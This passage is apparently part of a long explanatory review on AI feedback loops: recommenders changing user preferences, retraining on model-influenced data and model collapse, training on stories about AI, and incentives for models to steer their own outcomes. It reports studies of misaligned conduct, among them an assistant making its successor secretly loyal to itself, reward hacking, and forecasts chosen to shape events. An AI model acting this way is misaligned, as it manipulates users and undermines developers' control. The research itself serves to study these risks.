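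Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are safer but often permit nothing useful. Both would stop the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but they would also stop the piano lessons. Myopic reward rules out plans that take several steps to change somebody's preferences, along with much useful planning. It still allows clickbait, which pleases people now but makes them trust the system less later. A system that planned further ahead could account for that loss of trust and avoid it.

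All eight are harder to use in practice than in these examples, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every preference a person might come to have and what would happen without the system. Their model also can't directly represent what people think about changes in their own preferences. For example, Bob might be happy for a good argument to change his mind but object to a stream of videos changing it through repetition.

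### If every output has some influence

*AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that every model changes human values because any restatement of them does, whether a person or a machine makes it. Accurate models can also create feedback loops, though people usually blame these loops on bad models. A biased crime model sends more police to poor neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the arrests seem to confirm the prediction. An accurate model would also change where the police go, and so change the data for the next model.

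The post then imagines Gail, who likes archery, ukulele covers of video game music and crafts. An ideal version of YouTube recommends videos that match these interests exactly and ignores any new interests. Three months later, Gail has joined an archery society and is sick of ukuleles. Recommendations that match the original interests no longer please Gail, so the system has to abandon those interests to do so. Even random videos would have changed Gail's interests. The post concludes that there is "no categorical difference" between videos that preserve a person's values and videos that corrupt them, and that archery videos create as much of a feedback loop as propaganda.

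The paper extends the argument from personal interests to shared morals. If a parole board replaces a racially biased model that predicts reoffending with a fairer one, the public may trust the prison system more and come to see refusing parole as a duty. The better-aligned model would then change moral opinion as much as the biased one did.

The post is right that a developer can't aim for zero influence, and Gail's interests would have changed in three months even without YouTube. But effects vary in size, so a developer can reasonably ignore some and worry about others. Eight weeks of deliberate persuasion on basic income moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them by about half a point.

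A prediction also only partly changes what success means. It changes which video would be best to recommend to Gail next, but not whether a video suited her in January. The developer can judge each recommendation by her tastes at the time, just as a grader can mark ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice by the facts on the day it made the claim.

The conclusion about propaganda doesn't follow. A teacher and a con artist both change what people believe, and we tell them apart by whether they tell the truth, whether they hide what they are doing, and whether people can check their claims and walk away. Archery videos can easily pass these tests, while propaganda built on false claims fails the first. The post itself treats some influence as worse when it warns that institutions give AI models an authority that few people question.

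Some cases are still hard to judge. Suppose YouTube shows Gail only honest archery videos, but selects the ones most likely to turn her hobby into an obsession, because obsessed people watch more. Gail may be delighted with the result, but Bob is delighted with his conspiracy theories too, so approval afterwards isn't enough to justify the influence. A better test is whether Gail would have agreed if YouTube had explained its plan at the start. This test won't settle every case, since people sometimes refuse things they would later be right to value, but it separates many cases that the post treats as the same.

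### What to use instead

Which preferences a developer should use depends on why they changed. The later preference is better for the rater who learned about bacteria, but the earlier one is a safer guide for the rater who was manipulated, even though it favours the wrong advice about chicken. A developer who always used the earlier or always used the later preference would get some of these cases wrong. Penalizing a model for changing raters' preferences has the same difficulty, because someone must first decide which changes to penalize.

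Sometimes an assistant could defensibly follow either a user's earlier preference or a later one that conflicts with it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her initial preference, she can't change her mind, but if it follows the later one, it can't help her keep her resolution as she first asked.

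A developer could also use the preferences a person would have with full information and time to think. This works well for the chicken, where the relevant facts are few and easy to check, but less well for Derek. Nobody can observe what a fully informed Derek would want, and he may be unable to know what a poet's life is like without living it. In practice the developer would have to guess, and its guess could depend on the model if a chatbot supplied the information meant to make Derek well informed.

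*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing preferences as the basic target with standards that suit an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A doctor shouldn't hide a diagnosis because a patient would rather hear good news, and a medical chatbot could follow the same rule. Under such standards, Bob's growing taste for conspiracy theories would not justify showing him more of them.

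The drawback of negotiating a written standard is that people disagree about what a good assistant should do, and some will have more say than others. The model can also change the standard. If people get used to chatbots that always agree with them, they may come to see agreement as part of an assistant's job. But such a change is easier to notice in a written standard than as a gradual shift in millions of ratings.

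Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead propose governing how AI systems change preferences. They point out that people have preferences at several levels, from passing urges to long-term goals and values, and that these form partly through the use of technology. An AI system should therefore influence preferences only in ways that people would endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that leave people more able to direct their own lives. This addresses how preferences change, which the eight objectives mostly leave out. But it would require developers to track their users' values over time and decide which changes are healthy, and a company that can do that is also better equipped to manipulate its users.

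## Retraining on data the model has influenced

When a model changes what people do, write or prefer, those changes end up in the data that developers use to train its successor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop converges if the feedback is weak enough. But a video platform's rankings may affect what people watch more than the videos themselves do. Hardt analyzes retraining when the feedback is that strong.

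### A weak signal under strong feedback

Take a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video, and gives videos with high predictions a better place on the screen. Count watch time in minutes above or below the average video. If the platform deploys the predictions f, Hardt assumes that a video's average watch time becomes

αf* + βf

Here αf* is the stable signal (μ in the bank example) and β is the feedback strength. You can think of f* as the video's quality and α as the strength of its effect on viewing.

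The platform now fits new predictions g to the observed watch times y by minimizing the average of (g − y)² + δg², where δ is a penalty on large predictions. If m is the average watch time of a video, the first term averages to (g − m)² plus a constant. The slope of the whole expression, 2(g − m) + 2δg, is zero at g = m/(1 + δ), so the next model is

(αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

This holds separately for each video, so the platform can show some videos more often than others without changing the result, as long as it still shows every video. The predictions stop changing at αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance to that point by β/(1 + δ).

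Suppose α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and there is no penalty. A good video with f* = 10 gets 1 extra minute from its quality, plus nine tenths of the platform's prediction. Starting from 0, the predictions run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds. In the end, promotion accounts for nine of the ten extra minutes, yet the predictions are proportional to quality.

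If β = 1.2, the predictions for the first three rounds are 1, 2.2 and 3.64 minutes, and they reach 187 minutes after 20 rounds. A penalty of δ = 0.5 restores convergence, because each round then multiplies the distance to the limit by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. The first three predictions become 0.67, 1.2 and 1.63 minutes, and later ones approach 3.33 minutes, which is f*/3.

This forecast is poor because people watch for 5 extra minutes when the platform predicts 3.33, and a different penalty would have produced a different prediction. Retraining has recovered the direction of the stable signal but not its size. The platform can still rank videos, since one with twice the quality gets twice the prediction, but an advertiser who wants to know how long people will watch can't use the number.

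There is also an unpenalized stable point at β = 1.2, but the formula gives −5 for the good video there, so the model would rank all the videos backwards. A platform that only wants a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right direction under any positive feedback, however strong, unless the platform starts with exactly the reverse ranking.

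Even the ranking depends on the assumption that all videos respond equally to promotion. Suppose video A gets 1 minute from its quality and has β = 0.5, while video B gets 0.8 minutes and has β = 0.9. With δ = 0.5, the prediction settles at 1 for A and 1.33 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's analysis covers this case. Retraining still converges, but no longer to the direction of the stable signal.

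Hardt also shows how to calculate β from three successive models. In the example with the penalty, the predictions rise from 0 to 0.67 and then to 1.2, so the second change, 0.53, is 0.8 times the first. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.2. The platform can do this without waiting for convergence, but only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If a holiday had added 0.2 minutes to the second round, the third prediction would have been 1.33 and the calculation would have given β = 1.5.

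Hardt writes that if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This is true if quality is the only thing besides the ranking that affects clicks. But the stable signal is whatever doesn't depend on the model, so retraining could recover the effect of a lurid thumbnail or viewers' prejudice against an accent just as well as it recovers quality.

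### When the data are text

With unlimited data and perfect training, a language model would simply reproduce the word frequencies in its training text. Let P* be the frequencies in human writing and P those of the current model. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest is fresh human text, the next model is

(1 − λ)P* + λP

so its distance from human writing is λ times the old distance. With 10% fresh text, the error after t rounds is 0.9^t of what it was at the start. The fresh share can even decline, as long as it doesn't decline too fast. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough for the error to vanish, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are not.

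This assumes that each model trains only on fresh text and the latest model's output. Developers usually keep their old data too, which makes recovery much slower because the pool still contains the early models' errors. If fresh text makes up 10% of each addition, Hardt finds that the error falls only as t^−0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The table shows how much of the initial error remains, for a starting pool as large as one round's addition.

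| Rounds | Latest model's text plus 10% fresh | Everything kept, 10% of additions fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |

With no fresh text, the formula predicts that the model will never change. Real models trained on their own output do change, and usually get worse, because they learn from finite samples and don't fit them perfectly.

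### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, called its tails, and later produce output that hardly resembles that data.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, a model that copies the sample's frequencies never uses it, so no later generation of models can learn it. After enough rounds, only one word remains. Shumailov and colleagues also identify errors from models too simple to represent the data and from training methods that don't find the best fit.

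In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, fine-tuned the next model on those, and so on. The models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When each round included a random 10% of the original articles, they got only slightly worse.

The paper attracted a lot of attention, and some commentators predicted that AI text on the web would ruin future models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that 28 papers on model collapse use eight different definitions of it. In an earlier version of the Wikipedia experiment, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict real text) rose and then levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the term covers producing odd text that the first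 model never would have, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, in the vanishing-word process, the expected number of rounds until only one word is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. With the amount of text on the public web, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse. Rare words and minority dialects would disappear much sooner, which the researchers consider a real threat.

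### Keeping the old data

The early experiments mostly discarded the old data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained small language models on short children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and one sentence from the eighth round begins "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

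The mathematics is simplest for a linear model. Suppose sampling noise adds one unit of error in the first round. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds another unit, for a total of 10 after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all the data, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool and adds 1/i² units. The total is then 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. More data alone doesn't cap the error. If the developer discards the old data but makes each synthetic dataset as large as the pool would have been, round i adds 1/i units, and the total grows slowly but without limit. The language models showed the same pattern.

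This result is compatible with Hardt's finding that keeping old data makes recovery slow, because the two concern different errors. Hardt's developer starts with a bad model and wants to remove its influence, which old data preserve. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data, and keeping it helps prevent noise from building up. A developer whose pool began with human text has little initial error to recover from.

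The good data don't have to come from humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in the experiment. The result holds as long as the source of the good data stays the same while the later models change.

Keeping the earlier data does not always preserve the tails either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the error still grew, though much more slowly than with replacement. The later models still produced both men and women, but apparently no longer produced glasses or accessories. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the mathematical guarantees for accumulated data also depend on technical conditions.

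### Newer results, and what they assume

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved a more general result for developers who keep all earlier data and add fresh human data each round. It covers any training method whose error shrinks at least as fast as n^−p when trained on n genuine examples. If fresh data make up a share α of each addition (this α is unrelated to Hardt's), the error after t rounds is at most proportional to t^−p or t^−α, whichever falls more slowly, apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. With 10% fresh data and a typical p of 1/2, the bound is proportional to t^−0.1, as in Hardt's simpler model.

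They then fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. Its output became extremely repetitive without real text, but when 10% of the text in each round was real, the output stayed varied and the model kept improving at predicting real articles. The experiment is less general than the theorem, which doesn't directly apply to the loss that language models normally minimize. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image-style generators also remain stable when 90% of each training set is fresh.

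Many models on the web learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. A small model that learns only from a large one can avoid collapse if the large one learns from natural data. But if one model trains only on its own output, its errors grow without limit and it collapses. A second model that trains on the first one's output also collapses, even though it also trains on natural data, because those errors keep entering its training data.

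The disagreement about collapse is largely about assumptions. In the proofs, models collapse when they train only on finite samples of one another's output, but stay stable when developers keep the original data or keep adding fresh data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the stable case better describes AI companies, since they don't discard existing web data after training a model, but leave open whether the human share of new text will fall towards zero.

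### Bias and selection

Wang and colleagues prove that even in a stable loop, the models converge to a biased distribution if the human data are biased in the same way every round. If the developer gradually corrects the human data, the models follow at a speed that depends on the slowest of the training method, the supply of fresh data and the correction.

In that result, retraining preserves a bias but doesn't enlarge it. A bias grows when a model's output is more one-sided than the data it learned from. Suppose human stories about surgeons use "he" 70% of the time. A model that also writes "he" 70% of the time leaves the figure unchanged. But many systems favour the likeliest word, and a model that always chooses it writes "he" every time. If half of the next training set comes from that model, the figure rises to 85%, and with 90% model text it rises to 97%. Consistent with this, Gerstgrasser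 and colleagues found that replacing the data made models deteriorate faster when the models stuck more closely to likely words.

People also choose which outputs to post, and raters choose which ones a company trains on. If the model writes an answer with probability p and someone keeps it with probability r, the answer's share of the next training set is proportional to p × r. After t rounds of retraining without fresh data, its share is proportional to p × rᵗ. Suppose a chatbot gives agreeable and blunt answers equally often, and people keep 60% of the agreeable ones and 40% of the blunt ones. This mild preference raises the agreeable share from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% over the first three rounds, and to more than 98% after ten.

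Fresh human text helps less here than it did with sampling noise. If 10% of each training set is human text that is half agreeable and half blunt, the agreeable share settles at 87%, far from the 50% in the human text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet include selection of this kind or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Selection isn't necessarily bad. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites a proof that retraining on outputs people prefer leads to models that satisfy those preferences, if the choices are reliable. The agreeable chatbot is one such model, but it is a success only if people's clicks reflect what they want from a chatbot, and the chatbot may have influenced what they want.

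*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of selecting code for retraining. In each of five rounds, four small models wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the models trained on the selected programs, with no new human code. External filters used checks such as whether a program compiled. With self-filters, the model scored its own programs. The table shows how often each model solved HumanEval+ benchmark problems on the first attempt. For each type of filter, it gives the version that did best.

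| Model | Before | No filter | External filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. They prove that a self-filter does nothing once the model gives all its programs the same score, and in their clearest case the model's scores for its programs rose while the programs got worse. But the table gives little support to the external filters they tested, since self-filters did better for three of the four models. On a second benchmark, two of the models did best with no filter. A likely reason is that compiling is a weak test. With the compile filter, 90% of Qwen's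 training programs ran in the fifth round, up from 33% without it, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer.

### If the human source moves too

All the stability proofs assume a data source that the models don't affect. Hardt's source is P*, which never changes, and Wu and colleagues represent natural data as a point in the network with no arrows leading into it. People who say "delve" because ChatGPT uses it don't meet this assumption. Xie and Alanwar note that models are trained on their own output while speakers pick up the models' vocabulary.

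How much this matters depends on whether people keep lasting habits of their own. Suppose half of what people write follows the current model and half follows those habits. If 10% of each training set is fresh text, only 5% of the set is independent of the model. The error is then multiplied by 0.95 each round instead of 0.9, so recovery takes about twice as long but still happens.

Now suppose people have no lasting habits and move a little towards whatever they read. They start by choosing "delve" over "explore" 10% of the time, while the model does so 90% of the time. Each round, people move a tenth of the way towards the model, and the model, trained on 10% fresh text, moves a tenth of the way towards them. They meet at 50%, and a comparison with current human writing would then show no error, as with Ana and Ben. If people moved only a hundredth of the way each round, the two would meet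 at 17%. Real speakers are probably somewhere between having lasting habits and having none, since they later dropped "delve" but kept some other words.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this kind of loop affects beliefs. Many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every user takes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate, which the AI formed from the users' own estimates. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

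Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's estimate and λ₂ the weight that users give to the AI's, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. With N − 1 users, everyone's estimate converges to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, the confidence that the users and the AI gain from one another grows exponentially, while real measurements arrive at a constant rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

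The threshold is that low only if the AI adds up its users' confidence as if each user had independent evidence. If the AI were only as confident as a typical user, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and users would have to trust it more than themselves before the group went wrong. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against such errors.

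They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and a shift in what people ask about doesn't necessarily mean a shift in what they believe.

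A developer could try to limit the drift this feedback loop causes by using text from before ChatGPT, which AI companies already have and later models can't change. But that text doesn't cover later events or usage.

Newer human text is hard to identify. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) mixes model-written reviews with a conference's own reviews, which it labels "official" instead of "human" because some reviewers may have used AI. Wang and colleagues say the distinction between real and synthetic data is becoming less clear as people and AI systems draft and edit texts together. A company that believes it is adding 10% fresh human text may be adding much less.

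### Training on stories about AI

Text about AI is a special case because it can describe the model's own behaviour. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a loop in which people tell stories about how AI systems behave, the stories become training data, and the data shape how AI systems behave. Training on the claim that AI assistants deceive their users could then help make the claim true.

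In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the material about AI. One model's data included extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted as their developers would want. A second model's data included documents in which AI systems did the opposite. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from a third model's data.

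The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but none like those in the second.

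| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is the most persuasive result, because the model can't have learned those answers from matching documents. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model, at 45%, may have had only a weak tendency in either direction, while the documents about aligned AI produced a strong one.

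The researchers next trained all the models to be helpful and safe, as companies train chatbots. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, or even the last hundredth, gave most of the benefit.

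The harmful effect was less consistent. Documents about misaligned AI raised the score by 6 points on the matching questions but not on the others. After the safety training, the model trained on these documents did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the earlier examples made the bad behaviour easier to train away. But in some variants where the documents came late, the harm lasted.

Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, and their models were far too small for realistic tests on long tasks. A model's choice between two written options describes what an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools.

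Language models also wrote the experiment's extra documents to order, so the study can't show how deployed systems' behaviour changes what people write about AI, or how much of that writing ends up in later training data. A widely reported case of a chatbot deceiving its users would lead to news stories, but also to safety research and fiction in which the AI does the right thing. Whether the next model would become more or less deceptive depends on that mix, which nobody has measured.

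## When training rewards a model for moving the target

Tice and colleagues changed how their models behaved by choosing which documents to train them on. That training did not reward a model for changing what people write about AI. A deployed model can influence its own future data without any such reward, so whether training favours models that do this is a separate question.

Suppose a navigation company tries two versions of its app in two similar towns. Version A spreads drivers over several roads, where travel times vary from day to day. Version B sends everybody down one road, which jams every evening and always takes 40 minutes. If the company keeps the version with the smaller forecasting errors, it will keep B, because B causes a jam that is easy to predict, even though B's drivers get home later than A's.

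Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve a model's measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learning method if the method would find that behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. "Incentive" here describes the scoring and implies nothing about what a model wants. In the bank example, the incentive to overstate the signal was present because overstating it would have lowered the loss, but it was hidden because ordinary retraining returned to the accurate prediction.

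### Why fitting recorded data does not reward influence

Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. On records with signal *a*, the bank's average loss was 1/4 − 2*a*θ + θ². Training treats the records as fixed, so it follows the slope

2(θ − *a*)

which is zero when the predictions match the records. Deploying a higher θ would also raise *a*, by β for each unit, and this would add

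−2βθ

to the slope. At the stable point, where θ = 0.133 and β = 0.25, the first part is 0 and the second is −0.067. The bank's loss would therefore fall if it raised θ. Gradient descent never computes the second part, because records that already exist don't change when θ does.

Language models learn from existing text in the same way. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, calls such training *consequence-blind*. A model trained this way can still take the future into account. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply. Training also improves a model's early calculations if they help with later words, so a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" retrieves facts about the tower before it needs them.

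Training doesn't reward a model for predicting words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. Suppose half of all letters begin with "Yes" and continue in a standard way, while the other half begin with "No" and could say anything. A model that gives each word a 50% chance has an average log loss of 1 bit on the first word. If the model raised "Yes" to 90%, that loss would rise to 1.74 bits, and the model would gain nothing on the rest of the letter, because half of the letters in the training data would still begin with "No".

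### Four ways the incentive can return

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could nevertheless come to make predictions because of their effects.

One is search, where a model compares several possible predictions and outputs the one with the best expected score. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. No prediction comes true for these patients. If the model predicts 90%, they get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, they don't get it and their risk stays at 90%. The expected squared loss is 0.65 for predicting 90% and 0.58 for predicting 20%.

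The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, with a loss of 0.13. It is the highest prediction that doesn't trigger the extra care, so nine in ten of these patients die. Gradient descent would keep moving the prediction back and forth across the threshold rather than settle there, so some of the patients would get the care.

Choosing between whole models can also reveal the incentive, as with the two versions of the navigation app. Hudson mentions economic competition as one such selection pressure. Developers routinely save several versions of a model during training and choose one to release. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that if they choose based on the errors each version makes after deployment, they create pressure to steer the world, even if every version learned only from old data.

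A model could also generalize badly from historical data. Suppose one model has learned to report how likely the event is, and another has learned to report whatever will turn out most accurate. Both give the same answers on records from before either model existed, but in the intensive care unit only the second predicts 70%.

Finally, developers might build powerful models by a process other than gradient descent. Hudson doesn't describe one, but developers already improve AI systems by rewriting their instructions and keeping the versions that score well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that this, like training a model's weights, can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended.

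### Testing which methods find the incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to see which learning methods lead a model to act on the incentive. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared loss now and removes all of the first number's variance from the next round's loss. A method fails the test if the model learns to accept the higher loss now to reduce the next round's loss.

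The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The learning method was set to count only the current reward, so an agent passes by defecting. Cooperation would mean that training had favoured an action for its effect on the next round.

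Models trained with standard methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the models often failed, even though the loss and rewards were the same.

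Models failed even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's score, so this can happen without selecting on results over a longer period. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector tends to score −1/2. Selection therefore copies the cooperator without measuring any future reward.

A control experiment supports this explanation. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimate for defection came mostly from rounds that followed another defection, which made defecting look worse than it was. In another control, selection by total reward over several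 rounds also produced cooperation, so a longer time horizon can reveal the incentive too.

The researchers proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Each model moves to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever model arrives next. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of the standard methods. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

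Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small neural network chose the top article for each visitor and tried to predict what the visitor would click. Seeing an article on a topic made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed their interests both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

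The standard method also changed the users, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation, so the relevant comparison is between equally accurate models. Above about 60% accuracy, models from population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate models without it, and below that level they changed them less. Context swapping did not work well here, so a fix that passes the unit tests may still fail in a slightly more realistic setting.

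Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. The test is harder to apply to a finished language model because it was designed for learning methods. If a tester explains the game in a prompt and the model cooperates, the model may only be imitating people who plan ahead. Fine-tuning the model on the game, rewarding it only for the current round, would be more informative.

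### The best score and the honest forecast

The intensive care unit had no forecast that could come true, but a forecaster can have reason to misreport even where one exists. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), study forecasters who maximize their expected score. They give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI predicts a run with probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

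*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The table shows what follows from five predictions, using squared loss.

| Predicted chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three predictions come true, but predicting that a run is certain scores better than any of them, even though it is slightly wrong. It also makes a run more likely than the accurate predictions do. Squared loss also scores 10% and 90% equally, although the difference matters to depositors. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the related point that a predictor scored on what happens could lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers.

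Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the same basic form. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

S(*p*, *q*) = G(*p*) + G′(*p*)(*q* − *p*)

where G is a convex (bowl-shaped) function. An honest forecaster scores G(*q*). For squared loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, G(*q*) is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster who can affect the event can therefore gain by making it more certain.

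The formula also shows how large the error will be. Replace *q* with *f*(*p*), and look for the forecast at which the slope of the score is zero. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × G′(*p*)/G″(*p*)

For squared loss, the last fraction is *p* − 1/2. The bank's optimal model predicted that 70% of applicants with good records would repay, and the feedback strength was 0.25. The formula gives an error of 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points, which matches the gap between the predicted 70% and the 65% who repaid.

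Since *p* is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, the error under squared loss is at most half the steepest slope of *f*, or 12.5 points for a slope of 0.25. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors reached this bound for slopes up to 0.5. If the steepest slope, *L*, is below 1, only one forecast comes true, and the best-scoring forecast is at most *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) away from it, or 16.7 points for a slope of 0.25.

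A different scoring rule can shrink the error. If G′(*p*) is e^(K*p*), the fraction in the formula is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as one likes. To keep it below 1 point with a slope of 0.25, K must be 25. But then the rule penalizes a small misstatement about 270,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. A model trained this way might hardly learn to predict the less likely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such small errors has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

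These results are about a forecaster that takes its own influence into account when it chooses a report. Ordinary retraining doesn't, so in the bank-run example it would settle on a forecast that comes true, as it did for the night market. That forecast would be 10% if retraining started below 60%, and 90% if it started above. Retraining could still lead to a disastrous forecast, but because of its starting point and not because that forecast scored better.

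### Pleasing the judge and changing the judge

*Reinforcement learning* depends more on the consequences of a model's outputs than fitting recorded data does. It tries various outputs and makes those that lead to high reward more likely, whatever the reason. When the reward is a person's approval, a model can get it by *pleasing the judge*, giving answers that the person already tends to like, or by *changing the judge*, so that the person likes later answers more. One could test which happened by showing the later answers to a similar person who never saw the earlier ones. If that person rates them just as highly, the model has only pleased the judge.

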